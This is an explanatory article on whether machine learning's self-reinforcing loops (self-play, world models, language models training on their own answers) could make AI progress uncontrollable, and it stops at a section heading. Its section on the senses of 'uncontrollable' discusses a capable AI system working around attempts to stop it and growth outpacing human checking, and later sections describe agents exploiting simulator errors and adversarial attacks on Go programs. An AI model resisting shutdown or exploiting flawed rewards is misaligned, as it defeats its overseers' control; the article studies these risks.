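# Machine learning as a self-reinforcing process, and whether its progress could become uncontrollable

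## What does it mean to say that machine learning feeds on itself?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program works out rules from examples or from trial and error, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some learning programs make their own examples. A chess program can play thousands of games against a copy of itself and learn from them. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write solutions to exercises, and its developers can train it further on the correct ones. AI companies also use their current models to write code for the next ones.

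In all these cases, something a system produces today becomes an input to what it produces tomorrow, which makes the process a feedback loop. Since the 1960s, a number of writers have argued that such a loop could make machine intelligence grow faster and faster, until progress was rapid, ran without people and passed out of their control. This argument claims that there is feedback, that the feedback makes progress accelerate, and that nobody could control the acceleration. The dispute is about the second and third claims, because the first is easy to grant. As Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, most technologies arguably feed back into their own development, and AI has done so for a long time.

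### Models, training and reward

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions in a language model. It takes an input, such as a chess position or the beginning of a sentence, and returns an output, such as a move or the next word. Training sets the numbers. In the simplest case, the computer compares the model's output with the right answer, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a great many times. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) attributes the recent leap in machine learning's abilities to large data sets, model designs that can grow very large, and more computing power.

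Often there is no right answer for a model to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model tries something and receives a score (the reward), and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. Turing (1950) described this idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, before the field had its name. In his machine, a reward signal raises the probability of whatever came just before it, and a punishment signal lowers it. He noted that these definitions don't presuppose any feelings in the machine. He also saw that the method is limited, because the amount of information a teacher can convey through rewards and punishments alone is no greater than the number given. For example, he thought a child who had to learn a poem this way would be punished many times.

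Rewards therefore have to be plentiful, and people are slow to give them. A verifier removes this bottleneck by checking outputs independently of the model. It can be the rules of a game, a proof checker or the tests that a piece of software must pass. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes how this works for language models. The model writes out steps leading to an answer, an automatic check marks the answer right or wrong, and the next stage of training favours the kind of text that led to right answers. The supply of practice then depends on computing power instead of human feedback.

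Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Salvaggio cautions that a benchmark can only measure the sort of problem that fits on a test.

### Three different loops

In the shortest loop, a system learns from data it made itself. The board-game program AlphaZero learned from games against itself, and a language model can train on its own text. A University of Toronto article reports a warning from researchers at five universities that models trained on their predecessors' output could suffer "model collapse", a loss of accuracy and variety over the generations. Salvaggio compares such a sealed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so that the echoes build into noise. Something from outside the model, a verifier or fresh data, is needed to identify which outputs are worth keeping.

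In a different kind of loop, a system acts on the world, and the world's response becomes training data. A video site's recommendation system, for instance, learns from what viewers click, but viewers can only click what the system shows them. Problems may take a long time to appear, so the project page *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems* presents FairSense, a tool that simulates many possible futures of a system and its surroundings before deployment.

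Most of the alarm is about a loop within AI research itself, in which AI improves the methods, code and chips that people, or other AI systems, use to make the next AI. This loop produces better tools, not just more data. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says this is nothing new, since researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

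These loops differ in what they improve and how long each turn takes. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes getting better with time from getting better at getting better. A program that plays a million games under a training method its designers chose does the first, while a program that improves the training method does the second. Of these loops, only AI research aims directly at the second kind of improvement. The time for one full turn, called the generation time, varies enormously, from seconds for some self-played games to months for a new generation of language models.

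Any of these loops can include people, who may slow or steer it without breaking it. The forum post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* argues that even a system that appears to receive no feedback forms a closed loop with the people who observe its outputs and improve it in response.

### From Turing's pile to Good's explosion

In 1950 Turing asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", a term he took from atomic piles, the early form of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds resemble the small pile, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He did not claim that the comparison proved anything about machines.

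The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, forecast self-reinforcing progress in machine intelligence in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine baby would then be a matter of expense, and a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant faster than it ever had. He guessed this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he bet against it.

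The version usually cited came three years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

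Cunningham and colleagues find the origin of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" unclear, but they credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it and plausibly with coining it, citing his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky used the phrase to define "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and modify itself. He did not expect such a design to avoid the difficulty of building intelligence in the first place, because the system needs some intelligence before the benefits begin.

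The term "recursive self-improvement" has since acquired several meanings, which *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects. Usage differs even within one company. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, while its co-founder Jack Clark also recognises a "prosaic" version, a compounding speed-up in AI laboratories' productivity. The broad sense, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that help to build still better ones, is more useful, as long as one states each time how much of the work people still do.

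### The argument in five premises

Good's few sentences leave out steps. In full, the snowball argument goes like this:

1. Learning produces its own fuel. What a system makes or does can serve as the material, or the means, for further learning.
2. A better learner produces better fuel.
3. The gains compound. Each improvement brings about a further improvement at least as large.
4. The compounding outruns people, who cannot check and correct the systems as fast as the systems change.
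5. No practical bound stops the process in time. Data, computing power, energy and money do not run out first, and the remaining problems do not become too hard.

One can accept the start of this list and reject the end. A program that masters chess by playing itself is good evidence that learning can generate its own training data and that a stronger opponent provides better practice, but it is not evidence that skill at chess helps anyone design a chip.

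The argument for an intelligence explosion depends largely on compounding. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's precise statement of the assumption: within a certain class of systems, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Good treated something like this as beyond question, but Cunningham and colleagues do question it. In their analysis, the explosion may not follow, even with machines that design machines, if new ideas become harder to find or if the loop has to wait for some scarce input.

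### Loop gain

The loop gain, g, is the further improvement that one unit of improvement causes in the next round. If the first improvement has size 1 and g stays constant, the following rounds add g, g², g³ and so on. After n rounds, counting the first improvement as a round, the total improvement is (1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g), or n if g is exactly 1.

With a gain of 0.5, the rounds add 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Each round feeds the next, but the total never passes 2. With a gain of 1.1, the total reaches about 15.9 after ten rounds and about 1,164 after fifty, and it keeps growing without limit.

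| Loop gain | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 | none |

Early on, a gain of 0.9 is hard to tell from a gain of 1.1. After three rounds, an initial improvement of 1 has grown to a total of 2.7 in the first case and 3.3 in the second. Measurements of AI capability are rough, so an observer could easily mistake a loop that will level off for one that will not, or the reverse. A loop with a gain below one can still do harm, because at 0.9 it eventually multiplies any outside improvement by ten.

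A constant gain is also an assumption. If the gain starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.1 each round as the easy discoveries run out, the total stops growing at about 6.1. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that acceleration at one point in time does not imply that it will continue forever.

Yudkowsky, like Turing, used the atomic pile as his illustration. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. In the first human-made critical reaction, at Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, and Enrico Fermi's team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The count rose slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling takes about 1,155 rounds at a gain of 1.0006 in either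 case, so the difference in speed comes entirely from the length of each round. To estimate whether people will have decades or weeks to react to a loop in AI research, we therefore need to know the length of a round as well as the gain.

Yudkowsky described a different future for each range of k. If k is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which each further step in performance requires exponentially more computing power. If k is slightly above one, the result is an "intelligence combustion", a gradual rise in the growth rate of the whole economy. If k is far above one and the rounds are short, the result is the "intelligence explosion" proper. He did not intend the analogy as proof. He stressed that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate at which layer of bricks the pile would go critical, while nobody has a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve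 a thinking machine.

If the loop gain stays constant above one and the rounds are of equal length, growth tends towards exponential, meaning the same percentage increase every round. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for a stricter case, in which the percentage itself rises while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.

### Three senses of "uncontrollable"

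People who call this prospect uncontrollable may mean that growth has no limit, that it happens faster than anyone can check, or that nobody can stop it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. Compound interest has no limit in theory, but the saver can stop it by closing the account. A stick of dynamite can release only the energy it contains, but the explosion is over before anybody can react. A fire in an underground coal seam spreads slowly for decades and will end when the coal runs out, but it may be impossible to put out before then.

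Whether growth has a ceiling depends on how much harder each further advance becomes and how much room physics, energy and data leave. The language used here is often stronger than the claim. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which can happen in certain equations but not in anything anyone could build. David Roodman, who fitted such an equation to the history of world output, drew a sensible conclusion, which Cunningham quotes: "It wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big."

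Showing that growth is outpacing checking requires comparing how fast the systems change with how fast people can test, understand and correct them. Even a brief spurt of growth could outpace checking, without the systems' capabilities ever becoming very high. Cunningham and colleagues expect sudden increases in capability to leave less time for technical and social safeguards, with laws and institutions lagging behind. Checking is slow even when systems change at a moderate pace because, as Turing noted, the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it.

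Whether people can stop the process depends on their power and their will to do so. Yudkowsky observed that uranium bricks do not try to push the control rod back out, whereas a capable system pursuing a goal might work around whatever stands in its way. Companies or governments that could stop might also keep going because they expect their rivals to. But people still control much of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This is evidence that people can block construction, but it does not show whether an AI system would resist being switched off, or whether the people able to switch it off would do so. Measuring growth rates cannot answer those questions either.

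## How does a system improve by playing against itself or inside its own simulation?

The clearest examples of systems that make their own training material come from board games. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved partly by playing against itself. It adjusted its estimate of how good a position was towards the one it made a few moves later, a method researchers now call temporal-difference learning. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, combined this method with a neural network in TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon through self-play and came close to the best human players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, notes that such programs still relied on features of the position that people had picked. The paper's own program, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, received only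 the stones on the board and the rules, and began by playing random moves.

### One turn of the loop

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate, between −1 and +1, of who will win. One turn of the loop then goes like this:

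1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play into the future. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have rarely tried. At the end of the line, the network evaluates the new position, and the program averages this value into the score of every move that led there.
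2. The program counts how often the simulations chose each move. It turns the counts into probabilities and picks its move from them.
3. Both sides play this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. The program stores each position together with the search's probabilities and the final result.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its own probabilities come closer to the search's, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.
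5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next 25,000 games.

The training step minimises a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result for the player whose turn it was, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's estimate of z. π is the list of the search's probabilities for all the moves, and p is the list of the network's own probabilities. The dot means multiplying each entry of π by the logarithm of the matching entry of p and adding up the products. θ is the set of all the adjustable numbers in the network, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero.

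When the network's estimate is 0.4, the first term is 0.36 if the player goes on to win and 1.96 if the player loses. If the search gives 70% to one move and 30% to another, while the network gives each 50%, the second term is about 0.69. Its minimum is about 0.61, when the network also gives 70% and 30%. The last term keeps the adjustable numbers small, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training positions instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones.

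### Why the search can teach the network

The search can improve the same network that guides it because it adds information from computation and from the rules of the game. A network might give a high probability to a capture that loses the game three moves later. The simulations play the capture out, reach the bad position, and lower the capture's score, so later simulations try other moves. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the rules determine the exact result, so no estimate is needed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that averaging also helps, because the network's errors on many different positions tend to cancel out. Training then brings the network's first impression of a position closer to the search's result. The next search starts from this better first impression and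 so produces better moves again.

AlphaGo Zero played much better with search than without it. Elo ratings measure playing strength on a logarithmic scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search. When the same network simply played its most probable move, its rating was 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. Search was still finding much better moves at the end of training than the network chose without it. Those moves could still have been used to improve the network, although a network of that size may have been unable to learn them.

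### How fast the ratings rose, and where they flattened

DeepMind ran AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The second run used a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

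In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's account for general readers, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe how each round of self-play improves the system slightly, which raises the quality of the next round's games. This process is self-reinforcing, but its gains slowed. According to the magazine Discover, AlphaGo Zero overtook Master after 21 days. Master was rated 4,858, so the remaining 19 days, almost half the run, added only about 330 points. (This figure is approximate because the final ratings come from games with more thinking time than those behind the training curve.) By contrast, in the first run, the system started with random moves and passed AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, in a day and a half.

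AlphaZero, the successor, applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It counts a draw as 0 in the loss, and it drops the test match in step 5, so that one network changes continuously. Silver and Hubert's team trained a separate copy for each game and then played 100-game matches, against champion programs in chess and shogi and against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero in Go:

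| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day run) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Training took only hours because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games while another 64 trained the networks. In chess, AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours, or 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. In the final match it scored 64 out of 100, counting a draw as half a point, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 100 rating points, so more than half of the training went into a fairly small further gain. Part of the reason is that draws are frequent in chess, which Silver and colleagues point out compresses the rating scale, and many experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to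 a draw. In shogi, where draws are rare, AlphaZero passed Elmo within two hours and finished about 400 points ahead.

The height at which such a curve flattens also depends on human design choices. DeepMind's researchers trained networks of different designs on a fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games. A newer type of network raised the playing strength by over 600 points, and merging the two separate networks of earlier versions into one added about 600 more. These design changes added far more strength than the last 19 days of self-play. The self-play loop could not have made them, because it improved the player without changing the training method. One small exception was that the researchers used the network from the three-day run to tune the search settings for the 40-day run.

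AlphaZero showed that the method worked for games other than Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program that was both general and strong, since earlier champions in chess and shogi depended on techniques built for one game. However, only the training method was general, so nine hours of training on chess gave AlphaZero no skill at Go.

### Learning the simulator as well

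AlphaZero needs the exact rules of a game because its search has to work out which position follows each move. Such rules are rarely available outside games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a substitute for them. One part of MuZero turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. A third part estimates good moves and future reward from any hidden state. With these predictions, the search can look ahead without consulting the game.

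Training requires only that predictions up to five steps ahead match what the search recommended and what happened in the recorded games, so the hidden state does not have to resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari video games, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers. A variant reran the search on old recordings with the latest network, so the same experience provided better training targets as the network improved. With a hundredth of the game footage, its median score was still about seven times the human score.

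Errors in a learned simulator can limit how much a system gains from searching further ahead. In Go, MuZero with its learned simulator played as well as AlphaZero with a perfect one, even when both had ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari games, more search improved MuZero's performance only slightly, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

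The Dreamer family of programs goes further and does most of its practice inside the simulator. Its simulator is a world model, which *DreamTest* (2026), a paper on testing trained agents, defines as a model that learns how an environment changes in response to an agent's actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the procedure. The world model trains on recordings of real experience. From then on it can generate imagined sequences of states and rewards, while a network called the actor chooses the actions and another, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that lead to high imagined reward. The target for the critic at imagined step t is

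V(t) = r(t) + γ[(1 − λ)·v(t+1) + λ·V(t+1)]

where r(t) is the reward the world model predicts, v(t+1) is the critic's current estimate for the next state, and V(t+1) is the same target worked out one step later. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The number λ, 0.95 in the textbook's code, sets how much weight goes to the imagined rewards further along and how much to the critic's estimate.

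Every quantity on the right-hand side comes from the system itself, so the method is fast and uses few resources, but training can amplify the system's errors. For example, a driving simulator trained on few crashes might wrongly predict that a car can pass through a barrier. If the actor tries many routes and the one through the barrier has the best predicted time, training reinforces it. The better the actor is at finding high predicted reward, the more reliably it finds such mistakes. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this model exploitation and adds that errors build up over a long imagined sequence. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a serious error, a 15-step sequence would contain one about 14% of the time, and a 100-step sequence about 63% of the time.

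Contact with the real environment corrects this. When the actor drives into a real barrier, the crash goes into the next batch of recordings and the world model improves. The survey *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) reports that DreamerV2, which is trained with this correction, was the first program with a learned world model to reach human level on a set of 55 Atari games, using behaviour it learned purely inside the model.

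*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which had no such correction. It learned the building game Minecraft from recordings alone, without acting in the real game during training, and was the first agent to obtain diamonds that way, which takes a long chain of steps. Its developers call the world model "far from a full clone of the game" because its memory is short and it predicts the player's inventory imprecisely. They list small amounts of corrective experience from the real game among the next things to try. A learner can evidently improve well beyond its recordings by training in a good enough simulator, but the simulator's errors remain until someone collects new recordings.

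### What these loops had going for them

AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game, so its search never based a plan on an impossible move. It could also practice very quickly, playing 44 million chess games in nine hours, or about 1,360 per second. The result of every game was also unambiguous. In Go, this required a stricter scoring system than usual, because human players usually stop before every boundary is settled and agree on the score. DeepMind used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer count any final position.

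Self-play also keeps the opponent at the right level. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game and learns little from the results, while a player facing a copy of itself wins about half the time. The copy improves as the player does, so nobody has to design harder exercises.

Most activities outside games lack at least one of these advantages. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on poker and the board game Diplomacy, thinks self-play works for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss but is "so much harder to use in real world domains", according to the investment firm Amplify Partners. One difficulty is finding a substitute for the matched opponent. Developers can train a "teacher" program to set tasks for a "student", but they must decide what to reward the teacher for. Brown argues that a teacher rewarded when the student fails will set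 impossible tasks, and that one rewarded when the student succeeds half the time can just ask it to guess coin flips.

A method called PAIRED, which Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a second student. The teacher's reward is the difference between the two students' scores. An impossible task earns it nothing because both students fail, and the coin flip earns it nothing on average. In their experiments, the tasks grew steadily more complex, and the student coped better with unfamiliar environments. The method helps with task difficulty, but it still needs an environment that can score every attempt.

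### Superhuman programs that amateurs could beat

A high rating shows that a program beats the opponents it has met. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how close KataGo had come to such a strategy. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and plays far better than any human.

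They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because an untrained network loses almost every game to a strong player, the adversary first trained against early, weaker versions of KataGo, then against progressively stronger ones.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the Tromp-Taylor count favoured the adversary. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while this could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

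So they trained another one, with about 14% of KataGo's computing power. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, which is well above the best human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on good consumer hardware. KataGo usually put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

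The adversary played Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs, yet it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

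Millions of games of self-play had not corrected this weakness because KataGo rarely produced such rings when playing against itself, and so rarely lost by misjudging them. Training corrects errors in the positions that come up, and those depend on how the system already plays. The weakness was not obvious to people either. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it in the years that enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo.

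The weakness has been hard to fix. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the ring attack was under way. KataGo soon beat the original adversary almost every time, but after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried to break this defence and two others. A new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, which had much more practice with ring positions, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the updated KataGo. The final adversary still won 42% of games at the same search setting, although its training had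 used only 26% as much computing power as the defender's. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer lost 78% of games to a ring attack.

These defences helped somewhat. Attacks required more computation, and one new adversary won 81% of games against the arms-race defender at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. However, with each defence the program mostly learned to handle the attacks it had seen, and a slightly different ring worked again. Human players find the variations minor and no harder to answer than the original.

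With the network type ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, though they allow that the problem may lie in deep learning more generally. An opponent identical in strength and reasoning puts little pressure on a program to explore unusual positions, so the matched opponent that makes self-play so efficient may also leave the program with blind spots. Programs can instead be trained against a varied population of opponents, but this takes more computing power.

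Some recent work builds the search for weaknesses into the training loop. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents write programs that attack or defend a simulated robot or self-driving car. In each generation, both sides receive the opponent's last tested program and the records of their matches, and separate referee programs decide the outcome from the simulator's data. A single defence program has to face every attacker, so it cannot specialise against one. However, it can only prepare for interference that the simulator can represent. Language models have trained in a similar way, and *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a roughly steady gain in resistance to attacks that were not part of the training.

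## Can language models improve by training on their own output?

A language model first learns from text that people wrote. Its developers can then train it further on its own correct answers to a set of problems, let the improved model try the problems again, and repeat. In mathematics and programming, an answer key or another automatic check can identify the correct answers, much as the rules of the game determined whether AlphaZero had won.

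### One round of the loop

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 mathematics problems eight times each, and 30% of its attempts are correct. The problems fall into four groups of different difficulty. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Problems | Number | Success rate per attempt | Solved at least once in 8 attempts | Success rate after training | Solved at least once in the next round |
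|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 90% | 200 | 95% | 200 |
| Medium | 300 | 38% | 293 | 60% | 300 |
| Hard | 300 | 2% | 45 | 5% | 101 |
| Out of reach | 200 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 30% | 538 | 38.5% | 601 |

About 2,400 of the 8,000 attempts pass the check, and the model trains on those. On a hard problem, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, so the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. The first round therefore produces solutions to 45 of the 300 hard problems. If training then raises the success rate on such problems to 5%, the next round produces solutions to 101. The loop is self-reinforcing because the better model produces better training material. But the model never produces a correct answer to the 200 problems out of its reach, so its overall success rate can't pass 80% unless practice on the other problems helps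 with these.

### From worked answers to checkable rewards

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran this loop on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They gave it about ten worked examples and thousands of questions with known answers. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and they kept the reasoning only if the answer was right. They trained the original model on this collection, had the new model attempt the questions, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the final model scored 72.5%, which was 12.5 percentage points higher than GPT-J trained to answer directly and about as good as a model 30 times larger. The filter was crude because a blind guess among five choices is right 20% of the time, and any bad reasoning behind a lucky guess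 went into the training data.

Zelikman and colleagues found that the loop stalled once the model stopped solving new problems. So they gave it the right answer to each problem it had failed, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning as if it had needed no hint. They also tested STaR on addition. GPT-J at first got less than 1% of two-digit sums right, and after 16 rounds it got 89.5% right on sums of up to five digits.

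STaR depends on an answer key, but in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) the model grades its own answers. The researchers first trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new request and scored each out of five. Training made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. GPT-4, acting as an outside judge, preferred the second model in the series to the first in 55.5% of comparisons and the first in 11.7%, with the rest tied. It preferred the third to the second by 47.7% to 12.5%. The models also became better at grading, so each one produced better training data for the next. But they did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped the models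 use their existing knowledge, and they expect the gains to run out in practice.

Most developers now use checks that a program can run. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the dominant method for turning a language model into a reasoning model. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) reports that the model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the required format. It received no reward for the reasoning itself, yet it began to check its own work and reconsider its steps.

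The usual algorithm, called group relative policy optimization, compares several attempts at the same problem. Attempt i gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the average reward in the group, and s is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, each of those scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A single correct attempt scores +2.65, so rare successes count for more. Training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt according to its score. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) identifies this as one of the method's basic weaknesses. Another is that every step of an attempt gets the same score, so training also reinforces a mistake in a solution that happens to end well.

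### Models that write their own problems

Such training needs a steady supply of problems that the model can solve some of the time. In a proposer-solver system, the model also writes these problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a single model for both roles. As proposer, it may write a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. As solver, it sees some of this information and has to work out the missing program, input or output. The computer also checks the answer by running code, so nobody has to write an answer key.

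The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If a fraction q of the solver's attempts succeed, the proposer gets 1 − q, unless every attempt fails, in which case it gets 0. The proposer therefore gets 0.875 for a task that the solver manages once in eight attempts.

Versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on average. Practice on these programming tasks also raised the mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models, by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Models trained on coding problems chosen by experts gained only 0.65 points in mathematics. The larger models gained more, which fits the idea that a better learner benefits more from its own material. But these are separate models, so the results do not show that a single model's gains grow from one round to the next. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, because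 the starting models had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code.

Later systems have had trouble continuing to improve. According to *J-Zero* (2026), two of them, R-Zero and G-Zero, peaked in the second round and then got worse. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, blame the proposer's reward, because a proposer rewarded for difficulty can write convoluted problems that teach the solver little. In their experiments on formal mathematics, where a program called Lean checks every proof, over 80% of the proposer's theorems eventually had conclusions that joined statements with "or".

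Their remedy was a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each new problem for clarity and for relevance to a theorem the solver has not yet proved. After 200 rounds with the Guide, a model with 7 billion parameters had proved more of a set of 3,323 theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model proved in four attempts at each. However, the small model had practised on these same theorems, with 1,600 attempts at each. The researchers also helped by writing the Guide's instructions after reading many generated problems and noting their flaws. They estimate that the method would eventually solve 7% more theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning. The curve they fitted to the results assumes that progress eventually levels off, so we can't use it to determine whether a limit exists.

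In a narrow field, a small model trained with a good checker can compete with much larger ones. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model, trained with optimization software checking its output, outperformed a 744-billion-parameter general model on optimization problems.

### Checking the problems as well as the answers

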